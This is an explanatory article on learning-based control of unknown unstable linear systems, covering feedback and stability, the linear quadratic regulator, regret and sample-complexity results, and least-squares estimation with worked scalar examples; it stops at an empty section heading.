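# Stabilising an Unknown Linear System While Learning to Control It

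## Linear systems, feedback and stability

Control theory studies how to steer a physical process, such as an aircraft, a motor or a cooling plant, by choosing its inputs in response to measurements. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by acting and observing the results. Both fields study how to control a system whose equations are unknown. This is hardest when the system is unstable, meaning that small deviations grow unless some input counteracts them. The learner then has to find out how the system responds while these deviations are growing.

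Most of the proven results concern linear systems. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) gives two reasons for using them as a baseline. The first is that many systems behave linearly over the range where people want to run them, partly because engineers work hard to build them that way. The second is that a complicated method that fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw.

In discrete time a linear system follows the equation

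x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t).

The state x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the system at step t. The input u(t) is a list of d numbers that the controller sets after seeing x(t), and the noise w(t) is a random disturbance that the controller cannot predict. The matrix A determines how the next state depends on the current one, and B determines how it depends on the input. Recht's example is a unit mass pushed along a line. Its state consists of position and velocity, its input is the force, A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and B is the column (0, 1). So the new position is the old position plus the old velocity, and the new velocity is the old velocity plus the force.

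### Feedback and the closed loop

With one state and one input the matrices shrink to two numbers, a and b. Take a = 1.2 and b = 1:

x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

If the input stays at zero, the state grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step. Without noise, a state that starts at 1 exceeds 6 after ten steps, reaches about 9,100 after fifty, and reaches about 83 million after a hundred. A state that starts at exactly zero also grows, because the first disturbance moves it off zero.

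A controller could try to prevent this with a sequence of inputs fixed in advance, which Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, call open-loop control. Even with perfect knowledge of a and b the attempt fails. The plan can cancel the starting value, but every later disturbance goes on to multiply by 1.2 a step, and a fixed plan has no way to respond. The remedy is feedback, an input that depends on the current state. The simplest kind is proportional, u = Kx, where K is the gain. Substituting it into the example gives

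x(t+1) = (1.2 + K) x(t) + w(t).

Deviations now shrink whenever 1.2 + K lies between −1 and 1, so any gain K between −2.2 and −0.2 stabilises the system. With K = −0.3 the factor is 0.9, and if the disturbances never exceed 1 in size, the state ends up within 10 of zero. With K = −1.2 the factor is 0, and the state equals the latest disturbance.

For a system with many states, the same substitution gives x(t+1) = (A + BK) x(t) + w(t), where A + BK is called the closed-loop matrix. Its eigenvalues play the role that 1.2 + K played before. An eigenvalue of a matrix M is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv, so M only rescales v. Eigenvalues can be complex, in which case the state rotates as it grows or shrinks, but only their absolute values matter for the state's size. The spectral radius is the largest of these absolute values. When it is below 1, repeated multiplication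 by A + BK drives any starting state to zero, bounded noise produces a bounded state, and the system is stable. A stabilising controller is one that keeps the state bounded in this way.

Recht's small model of data-centre cooling is a good test case. Three heat sources stand in a row, each with its own cooling device. Without cooling, each temperature at the next step is 1.01 times its present value plus 0.01 times that of each neighbour. The eigenvalues of this A are about 1.024, 1.010 and 0.996. Two of them exceed 1, so the system has two unstable modes, and the faster one doubles roughly every 29 steps. The third mode, in which the middle source deviates in the opposite direction to its neighbours, decays without control.

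The spectral radius describes only a system's long-run behaviour. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, yet it moves the state (0, 1) to (10, 0.5) in one step before the state eventually decays. *Reinforcement Learning with Fast Stabilization in Linear Dynamical Systems* (Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes a closed loop by two numbers, κ and γ, defined so that t steps can multiply the size of a state by at most κ(1 − γ)^t. γ measures how fast deviations die out, and κ limits how much they can grow first.

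### Stabilisable and controllable systems

A system is stabilisable if some gain K makes the spectral radius of A + BK less than 1. Lall's Stanford lecture notes, *Infinite horizon linear quadratic regulator*, give a simple example of a system that no gain can stabilise, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + 0·u(t), where the input has no effect. Lale and colleagues point out that the optimal control problem is not well defined without stabilisability.

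Controllability asks for more: the inputs must be able to steer the state from anywhere to anywhere. Starting from zero and without noise, the state after n steps is B u(n−1) + AB u(n−2) + … + A^(n−1)B u(0). The reachable states are thus the combinations of the columns of B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B, and the system is controllable exactly when those columns span all n dimensions. Every controllable system is stabilisable, but the converse fails, and two states are enough to see it:

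x₁(t+1) = 1.2 x₁(t) + u(t) + w₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = 0.5 x₂(t) + w₂(t).

The input never affects x₂. Here B is the column (1, 0) and AB is (1.2, 0), which lie on one line, so the system is not controllable. But it is stabilisable, because u = −1.2 x₁ stabilises the first state and the second decays by itself. If the 0.5 were 1.1, no controller could stabilise the system.

Controllability is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't measure how much data a learner needs to control a system. In *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) consider a system in which A has rows (1, α) and (0, 0) and B is the column (0, 1). The input acts on the second state, which in turn acts on the first through the coupling α. The system is controllable for any nonzero α. But a gain K = (k₁, k₂) can stabilise it only if k₁ has the opposite sign to α, so the learner has to determine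 the sign of α, which takes more data the closer α is to zero.

### The linear quadratic regulator

In the scalar example, every gain between −2.2 and −0.2 is stabilising. One way to choose among them is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which minimises the average cost per step over an unlimited time. The cost of each step is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where the designer picks the matrices Q and R to weight deviations and effort. With Q = R = 1 and noise of variance 1, the gains compare as follows.

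| Gain K | Factor 1.2 + K | What the state does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | grows by a fifth each step | infinite |
| −0.21 | 0.99 | shrinks very slowly | 52.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.9 | shrinks slowly | 5.7 |
| −0.79 | 0.41 | shrinks quickly | 1.95 |
| −1.2 | 0 | keeps only the latest noise | 2.44 |
| −2.0 | −0.8 | flips sign each step as it shrinks | 13.9 |

The cost function penalises large inputs as well as deviations, so the best gain does not remove deviations as fast as possible. The cost rises without limit as the gain approaches the edge of the stabilising range, and is infinite outside it.

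To find the optimum without trying gains one by one, let V(x) be the lowest total future cost from state x when there is no noise. Lall's notes derive the answer from a consistency condition. V(x) must equal the cost of the present step plus V at the next state, with the present input chosen to make that sum as small as possible:

V(x) = min over u of [ xᵀQx + uᵀRu + V(Ax + Bu) ].

V turns out to be quadratic, V(x) = xᵀPx for some matrix P. Minimising over u then gives a linear rule, u = Kx, with

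K = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA,

and putting this input back into the condition gives the Riccati equation,

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB (R + BᵀPB)⁻¹ BᵀPA.

On the right-hand side, Q gives the penalty for the present state, and AᵀPA gives the future penalty if the controller applies no input now and acts optimally from the next step on. The subtracted term is how much the best present input reduces the total penalty. In the scalar example the equation is p = 1 + 1.44p − 1.44p²/(1 + p). Its positive solution is p ≈ 1.95, which gives K ≈ −0.79.

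A computer can solve the equation by starting with P = Q and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. In the scalar example, the values run 1, 1.72, 1.91, 1.945, 1.951, and each pass amounts to planning one step further ahead. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents the solution graphically, as the point where the curve of the right-hand side crosses the diagonal. For a fixed gain, the curve becomes a straight line with slope (a + bK)². If the gain is stabilising, the slope is below 1 and the crossing gives the true cost. With K = 0 in the scalar example, the slope is 1.44 and the crossing falls at about −2.3, although the true cost is infinite.

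Noise raises the achievable cost by an amount that does not depend on the inputs, as Recht notes, so the optimal gain stays the same.

The controller that minimises cost usually also stabilises the system. Vernade and colleagues observe that, without noise, V falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step, so it serves as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease certifies stability. This argument requires deviations of the state to add to the cost. In Lall's counterexample, x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) with Q = 0 and R = 1, only inputs add to the cost, so the optimal input is always zero and the state doubles at every step. The Riccati equation for this system has two solutions, p = 0 and p = 3, and the larger one yields K = −1.5 and a closed-loop factor of 0.5. *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming* (2017) treats such cases at length and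 notes that earlier authors called the largest solution the "stabilizing" one. Lale and colleagues, like most researchers on learning, avoid the problem by requiring Q to be positive definite, so that every nonzero state adds to the cost.

### Learning when A and B are unknown

Solving the Riccati equation requires A and B. A model-based learner estimates them from recorded states and inputs, usually by least squares, and computes its controller from the estimates. A model-free learner searches for a good controller directly, without estimating A and B. In the scalar example, a model-based learner might estimate a = 1.1 and b = 0.9. The Riccati equation for those wrong values gives a gain of about −0.74, which on the true system produces a factor of 0.46, well within the stable range. If the estimate of b had been negative, the computed gain would have been positive and would have sped up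 the growth.

Recht compared the two approaches on the moving mass, in runs of ten steps with little noise. One run of random inputs was enough to estimate A and B to three digits and compute a nearly optimal controller. Policy gradient, a model-free method that adjusts the gain by trial and error, needed thousands of times as many samples. Least-squares policy iteration, another model-free method, did as well as the estimated model. The comparison is weak evidence about unstable systems, because the mass's position does not grow exponentially on its own and each run was only ten steps long.

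The single-trajectory condition is a strong one because the state is never reset, so step 51 starts from whatever state the system reached at step 50. In episodic learning, the experimenter can stop, reset the state and start again, which is easy with a simulator but not with a power grid. Ten-step runs of the scalar example would limit the growth from any one start to a factor of about 6, however many runs the learner used. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) note in their survey, *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, that data from several independent runs permit similar conclusions about estimation under weaker assumptions on stability.

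Researchers judge a learner by two measures. The first is the sample complexity of stabilisation, which is the number of observed steps needed to find a stabilising gain with a given probability, say 95%. The guarantee has to hold for every system in some class, because an algorithm that always answers K = −1.2 would stabilise the scalar example with no data but fail on many other systems. The sample complexity also depends on the class, and is infinite if the class contains the coupled system above with every nonzero α, however small. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* also limits the average energy of the inputs in its definition, since a learner could otherwise use enormous inputs to drown out the noise and learn from very few steps.

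Regret is the learner's total cost over T steps minus T times the average cost of the best controller chosen with full knowledge of A and B. In the scalar example, a learner that settled on K = −1.2 would exceed the optimal average cost by about 0.49 per step, so its regret would grow in proportion to T. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average cost approaches the optimum. According to the survey by Tsiamis and colleagues, adaptive control at first aimed only at this convergence, and Lai introduced regret to the field roughly a decade after Åström and Wittenmark's 1973 analysis. When both A and B are unknown, the slowest regret growth achievable in general is proportional to √T.

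Sample complexity and regret can differ widely on an unstable system. Fifty steps of data count as fifty in the sample complexity, whether the state stays near 1 or climbs to 9,100. With Q = 1, a final state of 9,100 alone adds about 83 million to the regret.

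## Why learning methods need a stabilising controller first

A learner that starts with no knowledge of A and B cannot immediately compute a stabilising gain, and the state of an unstable system grows until the learner can. A has n² entries and B has nd, so the learner must find n(n + d) numbers. Each observed step supplies n equations, one for each component of the next state. Even without noise, the learner therefore needs a minimum of about n + d steps to determine both matrices, and the states and inputs together must vary in every direction over those steps.

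In the scalar example, n + d is 2, and two steps at a factor of 1.2 enlarge the state by only 44%. Growth becomes a problem in larger systems, even when the fastest mode still grows by a factor of 1.2 a step. With 50 states and 10 inputs, a deviation along that mode grows by a factor of about 56,000 over 60 steps. With 100 states and 20 inputs, it grows by a factor of about 3.2 billion over 120 steps.

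Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, reach the same conclusion by considering only the entries of A. Recovering them takes a number of steps proportional to n, so the state's size becomes exponential in n. They argue that choosing better test inputs does not prevent this unless the inputs happen to cancel the dominant part of the state. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, proved that for every algorithm without prior knowledge, there is some system on which its start-up cost is exponential in the dimension.

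Starting the system at rest does not help, because new disturbances keep arriving and each one grows. If the noise in the scalar example has variance 1, the typical size of the state after 50 steps is about 13,700, compared with 9,100 for a single disturbance of size 1. With Q = 1, the expected cost over those 50 steps is about 616 million with no inputs and about 98 with the optimal controller.

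### What fails in a real plant

These figures assume the state can grow forever. A real plant reaches a physical limit first, often that of the actuator, the motor or valve that delivers the input. Suppose the input in the scalar example cannot exceed 10 in either direction. At a state of 50, the system adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 at each step, which is the most the actuator can remove. Beyond 50, the state grows whatever the controller does. A state that starts at 1 passes this point at step 22. A learner that needed thirty steps would have a correct model and a correct gain, but it could no longer use them to stabilise the system. Fisher and Annaswamy (2025), in *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, add that actuator and safety limits may also restrict the test inputs.

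The linear model can also fail as the state grows. For a pendulum balanced upright, the linear equation replaces the sine of the lean angle with the angle itself. At 0.1 radians the two differ by less than 0.2%, but at 1 radian the linear version overstates the sine by 19%. A lean of 0.01 radians that grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step passes 1 radian in 26 steps. Because least squares minimises squared errors, the last and largest states carry the most weight in the fit, even though the linear equation is least accurate there.

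Some equipment would fail before either problem mattered. In Recht's cooling model, an excess of one degree in the faster mode grows to 32 degrees in about 145 steps. Lale and colleagues cite such uncontrolled growth as a reason the earlier algorithms that learn from scratch cannot be used in practice.

### What a given controller changes

Now suppose the learner starts with a gain of −0.3 for the scalar system, which makes the closed-loop factor 0.9. It can experiment by adding a random number to each input. If these perturbations have variance 1, the same as the noise, the state settles at a typical size of about 3.2 and the average cost is about 12.5 per step. The total cost over fifty steps is then about 620, roughly a millionth of the uncontrolled figure. The learner can also collect 50,000 steps of data, because the typical size of the state no longer grows with the length of the experiment.

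The perturbations are necessary because a and b can't be estimated separately from data collected under fixed feedback. Under u = −0.3x, the next state is (a − 0.3b)x plus noise, so the data determine only a − 0.3b. The pairs (a, b) = (1.2, 1), (1.5, 2) and (0.6, −1) all give 0.9, but they need very different controllers. The optimal gain for the first, −0.79, would destabilise the third.

A learner that always applies the best controller for its current estimate, without perturbing the input, can therefore get stuck. Suppose its estimates are a = 0.917 and b = 0.058. For that model the Riccati equation gives a gain of about −0.3 and a predicted closed-loop factor of 0.9. The same gain also produces a factor of 0.9 on the true system. The learner's predictions are right on average, so the data never correct its model, and its cost stays at 5.7 per step when 1.95 is possible. Adding a known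 perturbation η to the input lets the learner estimate b separately from a, because η shifts the next state by bη independently of x.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that starts with a stabilising controller and works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. During an epoch, the learner applies the current controller plus random perturbations. At the end, it estimates A and B from the epoch's data by least squares, computes a bound on the estimation error, and designs a new controller that tolerates any error within that bound. The next epoch uses the new controller and weaker perturbations. The paper proves that, with high probability, the system stays stable throughout and regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

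### How strong the perturbations should be

That exponent comes from balancing two costs. Exploratory perturbations with variance σ² raise the cost of each step by an amount proportional to σ², so over T steps they add about Tσ² in total. They also help the learner estimate the model. The learner has to detect an effect of size σ in noise of fixed size, and averaging over T steps shrinks the noise by a factor of √T, so the remaining model error ε is about 1/(σ√T).

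Dean and colleagues could show that the resulting controller exceeds the optimal average cost by at most an amount proportional to ε. Over T steps this adds Tε = √T/σ. The sum

√T/σ + Tσ²

is smallest, up to constants, when the two terms are equal. This happens at σ² = T^(−1/3), and both terms are then T^(2/3).

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, improved the first term. They studied certainty equivalence, designing the controller as if the estimated model were the true one, and proved that for small errors the excess cost is proportional to ε². The cost curve is flat at its minimum, so a small error in the gain adds very little cost. In the scalar example, the wrong estimates a = 1.1 and b = 0.9 lead to an excess of about 0.010 per step. Halving the errors (a = 1.15 and b = 0.95) reduces the excess to about 0.002.

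With this improvement the model error costs Tε² = 1/σ² in total, and the sum to minimise becomes

1/σ² + Tσ².

The two terms now balance at σ² = T^(−1/2), where both equal √T. Perturbations with constant variance would make the second term grow in proportion to T, and perturbations with variance 1/T would make the first term grow that fast. Ignoring constants, the new rate gives 1,000 over a million steps, compared with 10,000 for the old one. A learner that works in epochs of doubling length can set σ² from the length of each epoch, and the total keeps the same rate because the last epoch dominates the sum. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first observing that this simple scheme achieves √T.

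The smaller perturbations that lower regret also make the model less accurate. Putting σ² = T^(−1/2) into the formula for ε gives an error of about T^(−1/4), or 0.03 after a million steps, whereas the stronger perturbations of the 2018 algorithm give T^(−1/3), or 0.01. Mania and colleagues point out that certainty equivalence is guaranteed to stabilise the system only when the model error is much smaller than the robust design of Dean and colleagues can tolerate.

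In the same month, *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret* (Cohen, Koren and Mansour, 2019) achieved √T regret with a different method. The learner first runs the given controller with exploration for a number of steps proportional to √T. It then acts optimistically, using whichever plausible model predicts the lowest cost. An optimistic method by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) had the same rate but required solving a problem with no known efficient algorithm. Cohen and colleagues replaced that problem with a convex one that a computer can solve quickly.

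### The best possible rate

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, showed that the best achievable regret is of order √(d² n T), up to logarithmic factors. Their upper and lower bounds match in the number of steps and in both dimensions. Until then, nobody knew whether √T was the limit. The result disproved some researchers' conjecture that regret could grow as slowly as log T, as it can in many simpler learning problems with similarly curved cost functions.

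The lower bound uses the hidden combinations described above. For any matrix Δ of the right shape, the system with A − ΔK in place of A and B + Δ in place of B has the same closed loop under the gain K. If K is the optimal gain for the first system, a learner that uses almost exactly K cannot distinguish the two systems. Yet their optimal gains differ, usually by an amount proportional to Δ. To do well on both, the learner has to depart from K, and each departure worsens its performance.

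The same argument explains how the rate depends on the dimensions. Only the nd entries of Δ need perturbations. The learner can estimate the n² entries of the closed-loop matrix A + BK with almost no increase in control cost, because the noise itself moves the state in every direction. For the entries of Δ, model error adds nd/σ² to the control cost and exploration adds dTσ². These terms are equal at σ² = √(n/T), where each is d√(nT), the stated rate. The bound of Mania and colleagues scaled as √((n + d)³T). For 100 states, 5 inputs and a million steps, the two expressions are about 50,000 and 1.1 million, so the gain is large when a few inputs control many states.

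Simchowitz and Foster's algorithm takes a stabilising gain K₀ as input. Any stabilising gain will do, and its quality hardly matters in the long run, because K₀ affects only the part of the bound that grows with powers of log T. In the scalar example, starting with K₀ = −0.21, whose average cost is 52.5, would make that part about nine times as large as starting with −0.3, but would leave the √T part unchanged.

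These theorems establish how regret scales, but their constants make them poor predictors of how many steps a particular plant would need. Simchowitz and Foster guarantee the quadratic cost law when the model error is below 1/(54‖P‖⁵), where ‖P‖ measures the size of the Riccati solution. In the scalar example above, P is 1.95 and the threshold is about 0.00065, yet errors of 0.1 in both coefficients did no harm.

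### When regret can grow more slowly

The lower bound applies when both A and B are unknown. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, found two cases in which regret grows only with log² T. In the first, the learner knows B. It can estimate a + bK from the closed loop and subtract bK to get a, without any perturbation. In the second, the learner knows A and has to estimate B. It can recover b from bK only if K is not close to zero. With several inputs, the corresponding condition is that the optimal gain matrix has full rank.

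Without that condition, regret of order √T is unavoidable, even with one state, one input and a known A. The proof relies on systems that are stable without control. For a single state and input, instability makes the second case easy because it keeps the stabilising gain away from zero. If a = 1.2 and b = 1, for example, the gain has to be below −0.2.

Cassel and colleagues were also, as far as they knew, the first to bound expected regret without extra assumptions. Earlier theorems held with high probability and left out the rare runs in which a bad estimate destabilises the system, but expected regret includes those runs. In the scalar example with Q = 1, a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving a state of size 1 uncontrolled for 100 steps adds about 16 million to the expected cost, even without further noise. Their algorithm therefore still needs the given controller, K₀, after the warm-up.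 It checks the sizes of the state and the computed gain, and returns to K₀ permanently if either crosses a threshold.

Two papers from late 2026 explain more generally when slow growth is possible. *Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) considers changes to A and B that the learner cannot detect while it uses the optimal gain. Regret can grow as slowly as log T if none of these changes alters the optimal gain, and otherwise grows as √T. The main theorem assumes that the learner already has a model accurate to about T^(−1/4), which is 0.03 for a million steps. When A is invertible and the objective penalises every nonzero input, the condition for log T growth is equivalent to being able to identify the whole model under optimal feedback, so it fails for the scalar example with both coefficients unknown.

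*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) allows R to assign no cost to some or all inputs. With R = 0, the scalar problem has the optimal gain −a/b, which is −1.2 in the example and makes the closed-loop factor zero. The models that fit the data under this gain are those with a = 1.2b, such as (0.6, 0.5) and (2.4, 2), and they all have the same optimal gain. The learner never identifies a and b separately, but it doesn't need to in order to choose the optimal gain. The paper proves regret of order log² T whenever Liu's condition, extended to inputs with no cost, holds.

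Researchers are still working on better exploration at the √T rate for the general case. In *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026) reduce the penalties on states and inputs in directions where past data are sparse, which draws the controller towards them. The altered problem is usually still an ordinary LQR problem, so each update is quick to compute. They report better sample efficiency than the alternatives they tested in simulations of aircraft pitch control and a drone, with 40 runs of 200 steps each.

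| Work | Growth of regret | What the learner starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues, 2018 | T^(2/3) | a stabilising controller and constants that describe the optimal closed loop |
| Mania and colleagues, 2019 | √T | a stabilising controller |
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | √T | a stabilising gain, for a warm-up of about √T steps |
| Simchowitz and Foster, 2020 | √(d² n T), the best possible | a stabilising gain |
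| Cassel and colleagues, 2020 | log² T | a stabilising gain, and either A or B |
| Bartos and colleagues, 2026 | √T | a model whose optimal controller stabilises the true system |
| Liu, 2026 | log T or √T | a model close to the true system |
| Vignola and colleagues, 2026 | log² T | a stabilising gain and rough bounds on the system |

### Where the first controller comes from

To learn the system matrices A and B safely, the learner needs a stabilising controller, but the usual way to design one starts from A and B. This circularity is clearest in Bartos and colleagues' assumption that the controller computed from the initial model stabilises the true system. Nobody can confirm that without knowing the true system or trying the controller on it.

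Stabilising a system takes a much cruder model than controlling it well, which makes the circularity less severe than it first appears. Suppose the learner knows that b = 1 in the scalar example but believes that a is 0.5, which would make the system stable without control. The Riccati equation then gives a gain of about −0.27, and the true closed-loop factor is 0.93, so the controller stabilises the real system. If the learner had the sign of b wrong, the gain would also have the wrong sign and the system would remain unstable. An engineer who knows which way each input pushes may therefore know enough to stabilise the system. But when an input acts through a weak coupling, the sign of that coupling can be hard to establish.

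Those who make the assumption regard it as mild. Cohen and colleagues call it "not very restrictive", arguing that the operators of a realistic system know how to "reset" it before its state grows too large. Many plants also already run under a crude controller, such as a thermostat or an old autopilot, and years of operation are better evidence that it stabilises the plant than any model could be. Using such a controller avoids the circularity, because nobody needs to know A and B to see that it works. For a plant that is stable by itself, the zero gain is enough.

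Dean and colleagues also say the requirement is not restrictive, for two reasons. First, their earlier work shows how to find a stabilising controller offline. However, that method uses many separate runs, each from a fresh start, and Hu and colleagues observe that these resets keep the state from blowing up. The method therefore does not help on a single trajectory. Second, in practice the algorithm can begin with no controller and apply random inputs during the first epoch. On an unstable system, the state then grows throughout that epoch, which the assumption was meant to prevent.

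Critics reply that assuming a stabilising controller removes the hardest part of the problem. Hu and colleagues call the assumption "not practical", since stabilisation is itself difficult and matters as much as any other guarantee. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) says it "significantly limits the utility of these methods in practice". According to Fisher and Annaswamy, having such a controller implies either that the plant is stable anyway or that its owner already knows it very well.

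This last claim is too strong for a plant with a working controller, but it fits a new machine or one that has changed. The gain −0.3 stabilises the scalar system as long as a stays below 1.3. If wear or a heavier load raises a to 1.35, the closed-loop factor becomes 1.05 and the state doubles about every 14 steps. The old controller then fails at the same time as the operator needs a new model. For such plants, a regret bound that starts from K₀ leaves out the period in which the damage happens. The StabL algorithm of Lale and colleagues, however, achieves √T regret without being given a stabilising controller.

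Fisher and Annaswamy replace the assumption of an initial stabilising controller with other prior knowledge. Their method applies when everything unknown in A acts through the same channels as the inputs, so that a suitable input could cancel it. The method requires a known stable target system, known channels and bounds on the unknown parameters. In the simplest case, where each input has its own channel, it also requires the sign of each input's effect. At every step, the learner compares the predicted state with the observed one and corrects its estimates in proportion to the error. The proof of stability doesn't require an initial stabilising controller or test inputs, which only improve performance later.

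In their simulations, regret was comparable to that of existing methods when a stabilising controller was available and exploration was unrestricted, and much lower when there was no such controller or exploration was restricted. However, the structural condition is demanding and excludes the coupled system of Tsiamis and colleagues when α is unknown, because α acts on the first state and the input reaches only the second.

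## Estimating an unstable system from a short record

A learner without a stabilising controller has to estimate A and B from a few steps of data recorded while the state grows. Most model-based methods do this by least squares and bound the estimation error.

### Least squares and the design matrix

At each step the learner records the state, the input and the next state. Let z(t) be the list of n + d numbers that joins x(t) and u(t), and let Θ be the matrix [A B], so that x(t+1) = Θz(t) + w(t). Least squares picks the Θ with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors, which is

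Θ̂ = [ Σ x(t+1) z(t)ᵀ ] V⁻¹, with V = Σ z(t) z(t)ᵀ.

The design matrix V measures how much the states and inputs varied in each direction. It is unrelated to the cost V(x) in the Riccati equation.

Suppose the scalar system with a = 1.2 and b = 1 starts at 1 and receives the inputs 1, −1, −1 and 1, while the disturbances are 0.3, −0.5, 0.2 and −0.2. The state takes the values 1, 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 2. V has rows (10.5, −2) and (−2, 4), and the formula gives a ≈ 1.13 and b ≈ 1.07. Four steps are enough for a close estimate here because the disturbances are small and the inputs change sign.

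Substituting the system's equation into the formula shows where the error comes from:

Θ̂ − Θ = [ Σ w(t) z(t)ᵀ ] V⁻¹.

The first factor is noise multiplied by the recorded states and inputs, and V⁻¹ scales it down in the directions that varied most.

### The confidence ellipsoid

Textbook regression gives an exact confidence ellipsoid for Θ only if the regressors, here the z(t), are fixed in advance. In a dynamical system, each disturbance enters the next state and so becomes part of later regressors. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) notes that the ellipsoid is then no longer valid.

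*Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) proves a bound that allows for this dependence. For a single component of the noise, let s be the running sum of w(t)z(t). With the noise scaled to size 1, exp(q·s − ½qᵀVq) has an expected value of at most 1 for any fixed vector q, because each z(t) is determined before the disturbance w(t) arrives. The proof averages this quantity over all q, using a normal distribution. The result still has an expected value of at most 1, so it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Solving for s gives a limit on its size relative to V. This limit holds at all steps simultaneously, so a learner may check the accuracy of its estimate after every step and stop when the estimate is good enough.

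Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011), in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, applied the idea to control. In the form that Lale and colleagues use, the learner adds a small multiple of the identity, hI, to V so that it is invertible from the start. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true Θ then always satisfies

trace[ (Θ − Θ̂) V (Θ − Θ̂)ᵀ ] ≤ β²,

β = σ √( 2n log( √(det V / det hI) / δ ) ) + S√h,

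where σ is the scale of the noise and S is a known upper limit on the size of Θ. The matrices that satisfy the inequality form an ellipsoid around the estimate.

The error can be as large as β/√v along an eigenvector of V with eigenvalue v. In the four-step example, the eigenvalues are 11.1 and 3.4, so the ellipse is 1.8 times as long as it is wide, and its long axis lies close to the b direction. The overall error is at most β divided by the square root of V's smallest eigenvalue, so large variation in one direction cannot make up for a lack of it in another.

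Excitation is persistent when this smallest eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to time. The error then shrinks roughly as 1/√T, as long as β stays nearly constant. Lale and colleagues proved that adding random perturbations to the controller's inputs produces this growth in any stabilisable system. In one of their simulations, the smallest eigenvalue was much lower in the early steps when the learner relied on optimism alone.

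### Why feedback alone is not enough

Data recorded under a fixed gain determine only the closed-loop matrix. For example, with u = −0.3x, every recorded pair (x, u) lies on a line, so V has a zero eigenvalue in the direction (0.3, 1) and the ellipse becomes an infinite strip.

Besides perturbing the inputs, the learner can switch between gains. If K = −0.3 gives a closed-loop factor of 0.9 and K = 0.1 gives 1.3, the gain and the factor both change by 0.4, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. *Finite Time Identification in Unstable Linear Systems* (Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis, 2017) proposes this method with several randomly drawn gains. The gains don't have to stabilise the system, but the state grows while a non-stabilising one is in use.

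### How instability helps and harms estimation

Growth of the state also helps estimation, because the disturbances stay the same size and each step therefore gives more information about the growth factor. *Learning Without Mixing* (Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues, 2018) showed that "more unstable" systems are easier to estimate, contrary to what earlier analysis methods suggested. *Near optimal finite time identification of arbitrary linear dynamical systems* (Sarkar and Rakhlin, 2018) extended the analysis to eigenvalues of any size. The rates and typical values below are for a system with one state, no inputs and noise of variance 1.

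| True factor a | How the error falls with T | Error in a after 50 steps | State after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1/√T | 0.06 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1/T | 0.03 | 7 |
| 1.2 | 1.2^(−T) | 0.00005 | 13,700 |

The unstable system needs the fewest samples for a given accuracy in a, and reaches by far the largest state.

If the first few disturbances to an unstable system nearly cancel, the state starts growing late and the record contains little information. Sarkar and Rakhlin's error bound is therefore proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The guarantee is weaker in this respect than the one for stable systems, where the bound depends only on the logarithm of 1/δ. They also proved that the 1/δ dependence is unavoidable. For a = 1.2, making failure ten times less likely at the same accuracy takes about 13 more steps, during which the state grows tenfold.

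Growth improves the estimate only in the directions that grow. If the learner adds inputs of variance 1 to the system with a = 1.2, it can estimate b to within about 0.14 after fifty steps, because the information about b comes from the inputs, which do not grow. The two eigenvalues of V are then about 400 million and 50. Faradonbeh and colleagues describe the same imbalance in a system without inputs that has both stable and unstable modes, where the largest eigenvalue of V grows exponentially and the smallest only linearly. In such a system, the error in the whole matrix shrinks only at the slowest rate, 1/√T.

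Large states can also make small effects hard to measure. At a state of 13,700, a sensor accurate to 0.1% of its reading can be off by about 14, far more than the effect of an input of size 1.

The confidence ellipsoid also becomes too loose, because β depends on the determinant of V. In the same example, log det V rises by about 0.36 per step while the smallest eigenvalue rises by about 1. The guaranteed margin for b therefore levels off near √0.36 = 0.6, although the actual error keeps shrinking. This margin is small enough to determine the sign of b when b = 1, but not when b = 0.5. Sarkar and Rakhlin obtain sharper bounds by comparing V with a matrix that grows at the same rate, rather than with the fixed matrix hI.

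### When least squares fails

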